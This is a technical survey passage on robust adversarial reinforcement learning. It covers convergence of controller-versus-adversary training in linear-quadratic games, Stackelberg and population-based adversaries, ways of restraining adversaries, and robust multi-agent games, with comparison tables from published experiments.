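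In the example, the largest step allowed takes $K$ from −6.6 to −5.78. The controller now slightly undercorrects, and the adversary's best response switches from $L=-2.56$ to $L=0.40$. The credit for the adversary's effort drops from 13.6 to about 0.3, so the controller gains much less by letting the state grow. The next update moves $K$ only to −5.66.

Training the adversary to convergence before every update takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also tried shortcuts. Alternating single steps and updating both players at once each worked well in their simulations from robustly stable starts. However, some runs with several adversary steps per update failed even from such a start. They have no theorem for these variants and leave open which starts would be safe.

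Bu and colleagues prove that a similar scheme converges from a suitable starting point, whichever player takes the outer loop. They also drop an earlier proof's assumption that the net state weight is positive at the saddle point. That weight is negative in the example above, so the earlier proof wouldn't have covered it.

One NeurIPS reviewer asked why a designer who knows the plant's matrices wouldn't use classical robust control, and for a known linear plant there is little reason not to. Later work removed the need to know the matrices. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2021) proves convergence for a nested method that learns without a model. The work on derivative-free control by Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also bounds how much simulated data such learning needs.

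### Finding a safe starting policy

The algorithm still needs a robustly stable policy to start from. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with any stabilising policy and lowering its worst-case gain. They nudge each entry of $K$ up and down to see how the gain changes, then move $K$ in the direction that reduces it, stopping once the robust stability condition holds. Starting from $K=-4.6$, this method found a robustly stable policy, and alternating single steps then quickly reached the saddle point.

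They had no proof that the search would succeed in general. The gain isn't a convex function of $K$, and it often isn't differentiable at the points that matter. Guo and Hu (2022), in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control*, proved that every point where a suitable descent method could stop is still a global minimum if the controller sees the whole state and the disturbance acts on every state variable. The gain also goes to infinity at the edge of stability, which restores the barrier that the game lacks. For such plants, the search finds a robustly stable policy whenever one exists.

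Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, instead lower $\gamma$ in stages, using only a simulator. They estimate the current controller's worst-case gain, set $\gamma$ to that value, and use the double-loop algorithm to move towards the middle of the set of controllers that meet that bound. The new controller should have a smaller gain, so they can repeat the process. However, the estimate is usually below the true gain, and if $\gamma$ is too low, the controller isn't robustly stable at that level and the adversary may again have no best response.

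Their method also handles plants with several separate unknown parts, where a single bound on total gain would allow interactions that can't occur. This partly addresses Kwakernaak's objection that gain bounds are too permissive.

### Cycles

Alternating training can also fail without anything blowing up. In the passing game from the section on robust Markov decision processes, where the car goes south with probability $x$ and the other driver keeps north with probability $p$, the car's expected reward can be rewritten as

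$$\tfrac12+2\left(x-\tfrac12\right)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

The saddle point is $x=p=\tfrac12$. If each side trains in turn to its best response, the car picks south, the driver moves south, the car switches to north, the driver follows, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With small alternating gradient steps, $(x,p)$ circles the saddle point without getting closer, while simultaneous steps make it spiral outwards. The average over a cycle is close to the saddle point, but a designer who deploys the latest policy gets one from an arbitrary point on the circle.

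*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) attributes cycling in generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks trained against each other, to losses that aren't convex in the networks' parameters. Non-convexity can't be the whole explanation, because the passing game also cycles and its reward is linear in each player's probability. Without convexity, though, averaging no longer reliably fixes the problem. The paper's remedy includes a penalty that gives its game a unique saddle point. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves that alternating updates converge in a driving game with a similar penalty, but only for an idealised version of its algorithm.

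Convergence is even less reliable when the other player has its own goals. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) studied two controllers acting on the same linear system, each with its own quadratic cost. They sampled 1,000 systems for each of many settings of the costs and dynamics. Depending on the setting, the players would almost surely miss the Nash equilibrium in up to a quarter of the games, however close to it they started and however small their steps.

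In two simulated games, the players settled into cycles instead of reaching the equilibrium, and the average over a cycle wasn't the equilibrium either. This can't happen in the zero-sum version, where policy gradient converges from any start close enough to the saddle point. In this setting, an adversary is therefore easier to train against than a counterpart with its own interests.

### Who moves first

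The passing game also shows that the order of play matters when neither side can randomise. If the car commits first, the driver blocks it and the car earns 0, but if the driver commits first, the car takes the free side and earns 1. When both sides can randomise, the car's expected reward is the same in either order.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, point out that with neural networks the value of the game generally depends on which player commits first, because the return is neither concave in the protagonist's parameters nor convex in the adversary's. Since the designer fixes the protagonist's policy before deployment, they model training as a Stackelberg game, in which the protagonist, as leader, commits to a policy and the adversary, as follower, responds to it.

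Let the protagonist's parameters be $\theta$, the adversary's $\psi$, and the protagonist's return $f(\theta,\psi)$. If $\psi^\star(\theta)$ is the adversary's response, the leader's gradient is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}f(\theta,\psi^\star(\theta))=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{d\psi^\star}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}.$$

The last term, which RARL leaves out, accounts for how the adversary will change when the protagonist does. In a zero-sum game, this term is zero if the adversary has fully converged to a smooth minimum, since $\partial f/\partial\psi=0$ there. The double-loop algorithm is therefore already a Stackelberg method. The term matters when the adversary is only partly trained or has a different objective.

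Huang and colleagues instead reward the adversary for making tasks that the protagonist fails but another trained agent can solve. In their highway-merging task, a purely zero-sum adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the main lane completely, and the protagonist learned nothing useful. With their own method, the protagonist learned to merge, but the two methods differed in both the objective and the gradient, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

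In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a protagonist to land a simulated spacecraft whose engine commands arrived late, with an adversary choosing delays of up to ten steps. They kept the objective the same and compared the Stackelberg gradient with alternating updates and with three adversary updates per protagonist update. The Stackelberg gradient made training steadier and results less variable, though the comparison used only five random seeds.

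Computing $d\psi^\star/d\theta$ requires second derivatives. An adversary network with 5,000 parameters has 25 million of them, and the method must also solve equations involving them. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) lets the adversary make a limited number of updates and differentiates through those updates. The paper reports better performance than ordinary adversarial training under light disturbances.

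### From linear plants to neural networks

Little of the linear theory applies directly to neural networks. Every stationary point in the linear game is a saddle point, whereas two networks may settle at one of many local solutions. However, a designer can linearise the policy and plant around an operating point and check the gain there. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) still names linear-quadratic systems as the setting where researchers understand RARL's convergence. *UACER* (2025) attributes unstable training in deep RARL to alternating updates.

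The two failures carry over to RARL to different degrees. RARL limits the adversary's force, and its simulated runs last a fixed number of steps, so the adversary can't push the return to minus infinity as it did from $K=-4.6$. If the force limit is high enough, though, the adversary can still make every run fail. RARL also doesn't reward the protagonist for the adversary's effort, so the runaway from $K=-6.6$ can't happen in the same form.

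A controller can still learn to rely on a fixed adversary. In the scalar example without the credit, the controller trained against $L=-2.5606$ settles at $K=-4.23$. The plant stays stable, but the worst-case gain rises from 1.37 to 3.2. This controller looks like an improvement against the adversary it trained against, which is a reason to keep protagonist updates short and to test with freshly trained adversaries.

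Returns can also level off when training has not succeeded. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained a wind-farm controller by self-play against an adversary that corrupted its sensor readings. Training appeared to converge, but to a state in which the adversary dominated.

### Guarantees built into the policy

Another option is to make unstable policies impossible to represent, so that stability doesn't depend on how training goes. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, start from a linear robust controller and a matching Lyapunov function $V(x)=x^\top Px$. This measures the distance from the target state and must shrink along every run. For each state they compute the set of safe actions:

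$$\mathcal{U}(x)=\{u:\ \dot V\le-\kappa V\ \text{for every allowed disturbance}\},$$

where $\dot V$ is the rate of change of $V$ and $\kappa$ is the required rate of decay. A neural network proposes an action, and a final layer replaces it with the nearest action in $\mathcal{U}(x)$. The set is never empty, because the linear controller's action always belongs to it. The layer is differentiable, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the network through it.

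Donti and colleagues compared these projected policies with RARL on five simulated systems, under ordinary dynamics and under disturbances optimised separately against each controller. The table shows average losses (lower is better). For the projected policy, it uses the version trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| System | RARL, ordinary | Projected, ordinary | RARL, adversarial | Projected, adversarial | Linear robust controller, adversarial |
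|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, disturbance bound depends on state only | 27 | 33 | Unstable | 2321 | 1009 |
| Synthetic, bound depends on state and action | 147 | 80 | Unstable | 1669 | 1900 |
| Pole on a cart | 8.3 | 8.4 | 41.2 | 16.3 | 42.2 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 12.2 | 8.3 | 63.1 | 26.5 | 64.8 |
| Microgrid (small power network) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 2.17 | 8.91 | 0.99 |

The projected policy stayed stable in all five systems, and RARL in three. RARL also often became unstable during training, while the projected policy never did, which matters to anyone who wants to train on a real machine. But the guarantee covers only stability, not loss. On the microgrid, the projected policy's loss under attack was four times RARL's and nine times that of the linear controller it was built on.

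The guarantee also requires the designer to know a bound on the disturbance in advance. In these systems the disturbance can be no larger than $\|Cx+Du\|$, for known matrices $C$ and $D$, so it must be zero when the state $x$ and the control input $u$ are both zero. A counterpart that reacts in proportion to the plant's movements can satisfy this bound, whatever its objective and even if it is still learning, but one that starts pushing when the state and input are both zero violates it.

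## Restraining the adversary to reduce conservatism, 2019 to 2026

The protagonist learns nothing if the adversary is too strong, as in the highway-merging experiment, and stays as fragile as after ordinary training if the adversary is too weak. In RARL, the designer had to choose the adversary's strength. Later methods restrict where the adversary acts, how many adversaries there are, how strongly they act, or how much they may reduce the protagonist's reward. Most of these methods also give up part of the worst-case guarantee.

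### Acting only through the controller's own actions

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) confined the adversary to the actions available to the controller and defined two games. In the probabilistic game, the adversary chooses the action with probability $\beta$ at each step, which resembles an occasional sudden push. In the noisy game, the system executes $(1-\beta)a+\beta b$ at every step, where $a$ is the controller's action and $b$ is the adversary's, which resembles a constant force such as extra weight. The designer chooses only $\beta$, which implicitly defines the uncertainty set.

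The probabilistic game is a robust Markov decision process with a convex, rectangular set, so the theory from 2005 applies to it. Let $q(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ plus the discounted value of what follows. Only one player acts at any step, so the best worst-case value is

$$v(s)=(1-\beta)\max_a q(s,a)+\beta\min_b q(s,b).$$

Each player's best action in a state doesn't depend on the other's choice there, so neither player needs to randomise and it makes no difference who commits first. Tessler and colleagues prove that a form of alternating training converges to the game's value. Each round fully solves for the protagonist's best policy, then improves the adversary's policy by one step, and the error shrinks at least by the factor $\delta$.

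The noisy game lacks these properties. Suppose both players pick numbers between −1 and 1, the reward is the square of the executed action, and $\beta=0.1$. If the protagonist always picks 1, the adversary picks −1 and the reward is $0.8^2=0.64$. If the protagonist tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, the adversary's best choice is 0 and the reward is 0.81. The networks in the experiments output a single action per state, so they couldn't represent the coin toss.

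Those experiments built on DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Tessler and colleagues tuned their settings on Hopper, where the probabilistic game worked best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy game showed no clear pattern. On most other MuJoCo tasks, both versions beat plain DDPG with and without disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse than plain DDPG on InvertedPendulum, possibly because an adversary with a tenth of the control is too strong for a balancing task. Giving the adversary more updates than the protagonist also worsened results, although in theory the order of play shouldn't matter in the probabilistic game.

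The guarantee from solving a probabilistic game covers any random takeover of the controls with probability up to $\beta$, whatever the intruder does with them. It could cover a skidding wheel, which may resemble a wrong steering command, but it doesn't cover events that no action of the controller could cause, such as another driver pulling out of a side road.

### Several adversaries at once

Training against a single adversary can fail to make a policy robust, even when the adversary's strength is right. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk east in a wind that may blow from the north or the south. An adversary with a fixed rule always blows the same way in a given state, so the robot learns to lean into that wind and may fall over when it stops. If the adversary draws a new direction at every step, the gusts cancel on average. In both cases, the robot fails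 to learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained a population of adversaries and drew one at random for each run. If the protagonist learns to counter one adversary, another can gain by pushing differently. Because the adversary stays the same throughout a run, the method can also represent a counterpart with a consistent character, such as the driver whose caution affects both the bridge and the junction.

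They then swapped adversaries between training runs. Protagonists trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, although these had the same force limits. Protagonists trained against populations of three adversaries still performed well after the swap. The adversaries in these populations may simply have been weaker, so they ran a second test with no adversary and changed the friction of individual body parts instead. The table shows average rewards over ten seeds.

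| Task | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

The population of adversaries helped greatly on Hopper but only slightly on Ant. More adversaries weren't always better, perhaps because each one then trained on less data. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no convincing theoretical explanation for why populations help, and the method provides no bound on worst-case performance.

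A population average gives harmless adversaries as much weight as dangerous ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) instead maximised the average return against the $k$ of $m$ adversaries that lowered it most, and updated only those $k$ adversaries. This is close to the population method when $k=m$, and considers only the worst adversary in the group when $k=1$. The next table gives their normalised returns, first without disturbance and then against a new attacker trained against the frozen protagonist.

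| Task | No adversary | RARL | Population | Worst $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.77 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.87 / 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 0.68 |

Training against the worst $k$ adversaries gave the best results against new attackers on all three tasks and barely reduced performance without disturbance. The Walker2d scores vary widely, with standard deviations of up to 0.44. On Hopper, updating all the adversaries instead of the worst $k$ made the results much worse.

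Dong and colleagues also ask how large a group must be. If, for every possible adversary, some member of the group always affects the return to within $\varepsilon$ of the same amount, then the worst case over the group is within $\varepsilon$ of the true worst case. They conclude that about $1/\varepsilon$ members are enough, but their theorem gives only a lower bound of this order on the group's size, with no upper bound.

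A second theorem concerns adversaries drawn at random. If each draw has a chance $h$ of landing close enough to the worst adversary, then $n$ draws all miss with probability $(1-h)^n$. With $h$ at 1 percent, 299 draws give a 95 percent chance that at least one lands close enough. For a network with thousands of parameters, $h$ is probably far smaller, and the designer doesn't know its value. Dong and colleagues concede that the conditions of both theorems are hard to establish. Their experiments use adversaries that keep learning, which neither theorem covers.

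### Charging for disturbance

Other methods replace RARL's force limit with a charge on disturbance energy, as in H-infinity control. One way to bring this idea to nonlinear systems is a dissipation constraint, which uses a storage function $S(s)\ge0$, a kind of energy held in the system, and requires at every step that

$$S(s_{t+1})-S(s_t)\le\gamma^2|w_t|^2-|z_t|^2 .$$

Summing this inequality over a run that starts with no stored energy gives $\sum|z_t|^2\le\gamma^2\sum|w_t|^2$, which is the H-infinity bound. Peng Zhai and coauthors imposed a dissipation constraint on RARL's adversary in 2022. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues object in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) that this approach requires more knowledge of the system than they assume. The bound also requires the inequality to hold in every state and for every disturbance, which checking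 sampled transitions can't establish.

*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) keeps the penalty on disturbance energy but tunes $\gamma$ automatically during training. It estimates the protagonist's total cost minus $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance energy. It raises $\gamma$ if the result is positive, which penalises disturbances more heavily, and lowers $\gamma$ if the result is negative.

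Lee and Lee tested the method on a simulated quadrotor following a path in random wind. In winds of up to 5 metres per second, plain DDPG tracked the target more closely, with an average error of 12 to 13 centimetres against 16 to 17 for the robust controller. In winds of up to 20 metres per second, DDPG's error rose to about 36 centimetres and the robust controller's to about 22. They had trained DDPG only in mild disturbances, because training in severe ones failed, so part of the robust controller's advantage may come from training in stronger wind.

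If the tuned total is zero or negative, the ratio of cost to disturbance energy is at most $\gamma^2$. This holds only for the adversary that the program learned, whereas the H-infinity bound covers every disturbance. The quadrotor's cost also includes a constant bonus for each step of flight, which can make the total cost negative. A negative cost satisfies the inequality for any $\gamma$, so the bound is then uninformative.

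In a later paper, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, dropped the explicit charge. Their adversary maximises the ratio $C/E$ of total cost to disturbance energy. It follows the gradient of the ratio's logarithm,

$$\frac{\nabla C}{C}-\frac{\nabla E}{E},$$

so a harder push pays only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than the energy. The protagonist simply reduces $C$, as in RARL.

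If a run has a positive cost even without disturbance, the pure ratio grows without limit as $E$ shrinks, so the adversary could make it arbitrarily large by barely pushing. The implementation avoids this by adding 1 to each denominator. If the cost is roughly $c_0+gE$, pushing harder then benefits the adversary only when $g$ exceeds $c_0+1$. The added 1 therefore acts as an implicit penalty on disturbance, and its effect depends on the units of cost and force.

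The method did very well at balancing a double pendulum on a cart. Its average cost without disturbance was 0.08, about a thirtieth of plain DDPG's. Under a constant sideways force of 4 units, the pendulum fell over in 8 percent of runs, compared with at least 54 percent for RARL and the other main baselines. A force of 6, outside the training range, toppled it in 78 percent of runs. The method also did poorly when the lower link was half as heavy as in training and the upper link twice as heavy, with a cost of 6.17 against 1.65 for the probabilistic action-robust method.

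Replacing the learned adversary with random forces recovered part of the benefit. Under a force of 2, the cost was 2.54, compared with 0.62 for the ratio method. Lee and Lee state that the ratio gives no formal H-infinity guarantee because they evaluate it for one pair of policies and don't take its largest value over all disturbances.

### An adversary that makes mistakes

Reddi and colleagues kept the adversary at full strength but made it err more often at first. It picks action $b$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-Q(s,b)/\tau)$, where $Q(s,b)$ is the protagonist's return after $b$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how often the adversary errs, and at very high temperatures it picks at random. If one action would leave the protagonist a return of 6 and another a return of 10, the adversary picks the more harmful one 73 percent of the time at $\tau=4$ and 98 percent of the time at $\tau=1$.

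When both players choose this way in response to each other, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this concept in 1995 for players who usually, but not always, choose the better option. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses the same smoothing to make the equilibrium unique and learning more stable. As the smoothing shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

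Reddi and colleagues start training with an almost random adversary. They then lower the temperature, making the adversary more rational, but only as far as the protagonist's return stays above a threshold. They also tried a fully rational adversary whose force limit rose by the same rule. Compared with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm without an adversary, the temperature schedule improved returns under changed masses, friction and similar properties by 48.7 percent over 15 tasks, while the force schedule lowered them by 3.3 percent.

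In a maze with a side wind, a four-legged robot trained with the temperature schedule learned to anchor itself with one leg and could withstand wind four times as strong as in training. The final adversary is almost fully rational, so the last stage of training has the same objective as RARL. The schedule makes a good policy easier to find, but it doesn't remove conservatism that comes from the objective.

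### Keeping the task possible

A disturbance that is harmless in one place can be decisive in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An attack on open ground leaves the protagonist time to recover, but an equally strong attack on the bridge may make crossing impossible. The attack can teach the protagonist to take another route if there is one, but if the bridge is the only way across, the protagonist can learn nothing useful.

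They therefore require every attack to leave a fixed share $c$ of the achievable reward within reach. For each state and action,

$$Q_{\text{attacked}}\ge Q_{\text{worst}}+c\,(Q_{\text{nominal}}-Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

where each $Q$ is the best return possible for a policy adapted to those conditions. With $c=0$ the adversary may use any attack in the uncertainty set, and with $c=1$ it may not reduce the achievable return at all.

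The share acts roughly as a weight on nominal performance. In the first section's example of two cars at a narrow bridge, driving on earned 9 in the nominal case and 3 in the worst case, while waiting always earned 4. If the adversary uses its full allowance, driving on is worth $3+6c$, so the car drives on once $c$ exceeds one sixth. The plain max-min objective would make it wait. In longer tasks the share is only approximately such a weight, because the blended values may not match the returns of any possible environment. If the uncertainty set is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, the blend ranks actions exactly as the nominal model does, and the protagonist never learns to prefer a safer route.

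For neural networks, the program trains a critic to predict the return after attacks of different sizes and uses those predictions to limit the attack in each state. Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with an adversary that corrupted the observations. Protagonists trained with a constant attack size did well mainly at that size. Protagonists trained with $c=0.6$ scored higher than those trained with constant or randomly sized attacks, both without an attack and at every attack size tested. The results come from three seeds, and the researchers left attacks on the dynamics for later work. The preserved share limits attacks only during training, so it gives no lower bound on the finished policy's return.

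*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also discourages the adversary from attacking in dangerous states. The adversary minimises $r+\mathcal{R}(s)$, where $r$ is the protagonist's reward and $\mathcal{R}(s)$ is a risk score that rises when, for example, a walking robot's torso drops too low. Pushing a robot that is already falling therefore counts against the adversary. On a simulated walker this gave higher and steadier returns than attacking harder in risky states. But the adversary no longer minimises the protagonist's return, so the game isn't zero-sum and its solution isn't the worst case. The protagonist also gets less practice at recovering from disturbances while it is stumbling, and real disturbances don't weaken at those moments.

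### Softer objectives and regularisation

Conditional value at risk replaces the single worst case with the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Training on the worst $k$ of $m$ adversaries does this with $\alpha=k/m$. Vinitsky and colleagues describe an earlier method, EPOpt, that does the same for domain randomisation by training only on the physical parameters with the lowest returns. This selection may be needed because, in their own HalfCheetah experiments, the policy trained by domain randomisation concentrated on low friction values at the expense of the rest, and its average performance fell below that of ordinary training. Changing the friction range solved the problem.

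The same measure, the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, equals the lowest average return an adversary can produce if it can multiply the probability of any case by at most $1/\alpha$. Suppose a designer believes that 5 percent of drivers never yield. With $\alpha=0.1$, the objective protects the average return even if the true figure is as high as 50 percent. If the designer assigns such drivers zero probability, the objective offers no protection against them.

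Another option is to let the adversary choose any distribution $p$ over next states but charge it $\lambda$ per unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal $\hat p$. Its best choice has a closed form:

$$\min_p\Big[\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')+\lambda D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\Big]=-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side contains no adversary, so a planner can compute it directly. It is the exponential objective of risk-sensitive control, with $\lambda$ in place of $2\gamma^2$. The penalty $\lambda$ and the radius of an uncertainty set are dual to each other. In the earlier road example, a radius of 0.0226 let Nature raise the probability of a slow road from 0.3 to 0.4, and a penalty of about 9 leads to the same choice. A penalty is often easier to optimise, but a radius is easier to justify from data.

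Some worst cases reduce to an even simpler penalty. For a total-variation set of radius $\rho$, the worst-case average is the nominal average minus $\rho$ times the gap between the best and worst next-state values, as long as the best outcome has probability at least $\rho$. In the road example, the worst-case average is $8.8-0.1\times10=7.8$. A planner that subtracts this penalty at every step solves the robust problem without searching for an adversary.

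Entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for acting unpredictably, also solves a robust problem. A policy's entropy $H(\pi)$ is the smallest value of $-\sum_a\pi(a)\log u(a)$ over all distributions $u$, reached at $u=\pi$. The regularised objective for a single decision is therefore

$$\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)+\tau H(\pi)=\min_u\sum_a\pi(a)\big[r(a)-\tau\log u(a)\big].$$

In this reading, an adversary adds a bonus of $-\tau\log u(a)$ to the reward for each action, with the smallest bonuses going to the actions the policy uses most. The best regularised policy is the max-min policy for one specific set of reward functions. Applying the argument in every state extends it to longer tasks. SAC uses this kind of regularisation, so it already has some protection against errors in the reward, even when it serves as a baseline "without an adversary". This result alone doesn't cover errors in the dynamics.

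### Scores on the same tasks

Two groups compared several of these methods on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. The first two numerical columns below give the changes relative to SAC that Reddi and colleagues measured over 15 tasks. The remaining columns give the average returns that Wu and colleagues measured after training a new attacker against each frozen protagonist except SAC, which they tested without an attacker. Langevin noise is random noise added to the updates to help training escape poor solutions.

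| Method | Performance | Under changed physics | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | baseline | baseline | 261 | 119 | 275 | 498 |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% | 258 | 153 | 268 | 498 |
| RARL with Langevin noise | −16.6% | +20.0% | 233 | 135 | 227 | 238 |
| Hand-set force schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% | 229 | 144 | 193 | 301 |
| Temperature schedule | +4.2% | +48.7% | 254 | 145 | 293 | 498 |
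| Risk-sensitive adversary | not tested | not tested | 300 | 190 | 310 | 499 |

The temperature schedule clearly beats RARL in the first study, but in the second it is ahead on Cheetah-Run and slightly behind on Walker-Run and Hopper-Stand. The risk-sensitive method has the highest average on every task, but with only five seeds its lead is often smaller than the variation between runs. On Hopper-Stand, its standard deviation is as large as its average. The method also penalizes disagreement between the two networks that estimate returns, so its scores don't measure the effect of the gentler adversary alone.

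Lee and Lee's results for a single pendulum on a cart allow a direct comparison of nominal and disturbed costs. Lower costs are better.

| Method | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Probabilistic action-robust | 4.24 | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| Noisy action-robust | 8.17 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
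| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

On this easy task, the two action-robust methods had seven and thirteen times DDPG's nominal cost and did worse than it in both disturbed tests. The ratio method tripled the nominal cost and made only a modest gain under changed masses. With 20 seeds, its differences from the best baseline in each column weren't statistically significant. Restraining the adversary helped most on tasks such as the double pendulum, where falls are hard to recover from. Plain DDPG did badly on those tasks even without disturbance, so much of the gain probably came from learning the nominal task better.

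As with RARL, a high score against a trained attacker shows only that this attacker failed to do more damage. In the swap test, protagonists looked safe until they were tested against an adversary from another training run. Repeating the attack helps, but if each attempt has a one in ten chance of finding a weakness, ten independent attempts will all miss it about 35 percent of the time. Averaging scores over attackers can hide a weakness that one of them found, because the worst-case value depends only on the most damaging attack.

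Tests with fixed masses, friction or forces, such as those in the RRLS benchmark, are easier to reproduce because they don't depend on an attacker's skill, but they cover only the values tested. Lee and Lee likewise describe their constant forces as a held-out disturbance, not a worst-case evaluation.

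## Opponents that learn: robust games and trained attackers, 2019 to 2026

The adversaries described so far mostly represented wind, friction and errors in the model. In many tasks, though, the uncertain part is another decision-maker, such as a rival robot or an opponent in a board game. This decision-maker can learn and usually has its own goal.

### Expecting the worst from every other agent

Agents that learn together tend to become specialised to one another. A policy may do well against its training partners and fail as soon as one of them changes its strategy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, tried to prevent this with an algorithm called M3DDPG. It builds on MADDPG, a multi-agent version of DDPG in which each agent acts on its own observations but learns from a critic that receives every agent's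 actions. In M3DDPG, agent $i$'s critic estimates the return if all the others choose the most harmful actions from the next step onwards:

$$Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=r_i+\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'_j,\;j\neq i}Q_i(s',a'_1,\dots,a'_N)\Big],\qquad a'_i=\mu_i(s').$$

Here $\mu_i$ is agent $i$'s policy, which picks one definite action in each state. The other agents choose after that action, so they have the same advantage as the driver in the passing game who sees which side the car has taken.

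With continuous actions, finding the exact minimum at every update would take too long. M3DDPG instead moves each of the other agents' actions a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers $Q_i$ fastest:

$$a_j^\star=a_j-\alpha\,\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|},\qquad g_j=\nabla_{a_j}Q_i .$$

The distance $\alpha$ works like the radius of an uncertainty set around the counterparts' current behaviour. At $\alpha=0$ the algorithm is MADDPG, and if $\alpha$ is too large, the agents may learn nothing useful. Li and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They found that shifting teammates' actions slightly also improved the results, even though teammates aren't competitors.

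They tested the algorithm in four small simulated games. In one, three slow predators chase a faster prey around obstacles. In another, two agents exchange a coded message while a third listens in. In every game, a team trained with M3DDPG scored highest against a MADDPG opponent, and a MADDPG team scored lowest against an M3DDPG opponent. The researchers then froze each team and trained a new opponent from scratch, rewarding it only for lowering the team's reward. The M3DDPG teams again did better in all four games. This second test is harder because the opponents in the original games have aims other than doing harm.

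A small gradient step can only find harmful actions close to what the counterpart already does. Suppose a truck follows another closely to save fuel. If the leader changes its speed by $b$, the follower's return is $10-b$, because the follower burns more fuel when the gap widens, but the return drops to 0 if $b$ is below $-0.5$, because the trucks collide. Starting from $b=0$ with $\alpha=0.1$, the gradient step makes the leader speed up slightly, which lowers the return to 9.9, so the follower never trains against hard braking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may still do badly against drastically different strategies.

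### Robust Markov games

M3DDPG guards against changes in the other agents' behaviour. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, studied errors in the model of the game's rewards and transition probabilities. They were motivated by autonomous car racing, where policies trained in simulation often do worse than expected on a real track. They used the robust Markov game, which Kardeş and coauthors had introduced in operations research.

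In each state $s$, player $i$ considers a set $\mathcal{R}_i(s)$ of possible rewards and a set $\mathcal{P}(s)$ of possible transition probabilities. If the other players follow policies $\pi_j^\star$, player $i$'s best worst-case return satisfies

$$v_i(s)=\max_{\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{r_i\in\mathcal{R}_i(s),\,P\in\mathcal{P}(s)}\;\sum_{a}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^\star(a_j\mid s)\Big[r_i(s,a)+\delta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s')\Big],$$

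where $a$ is the joint action, a list of one action per player. In a robust equilibrium, every player's policy achieves this maximum at the same time, so no player can raise its own worst-case return by changing alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded.

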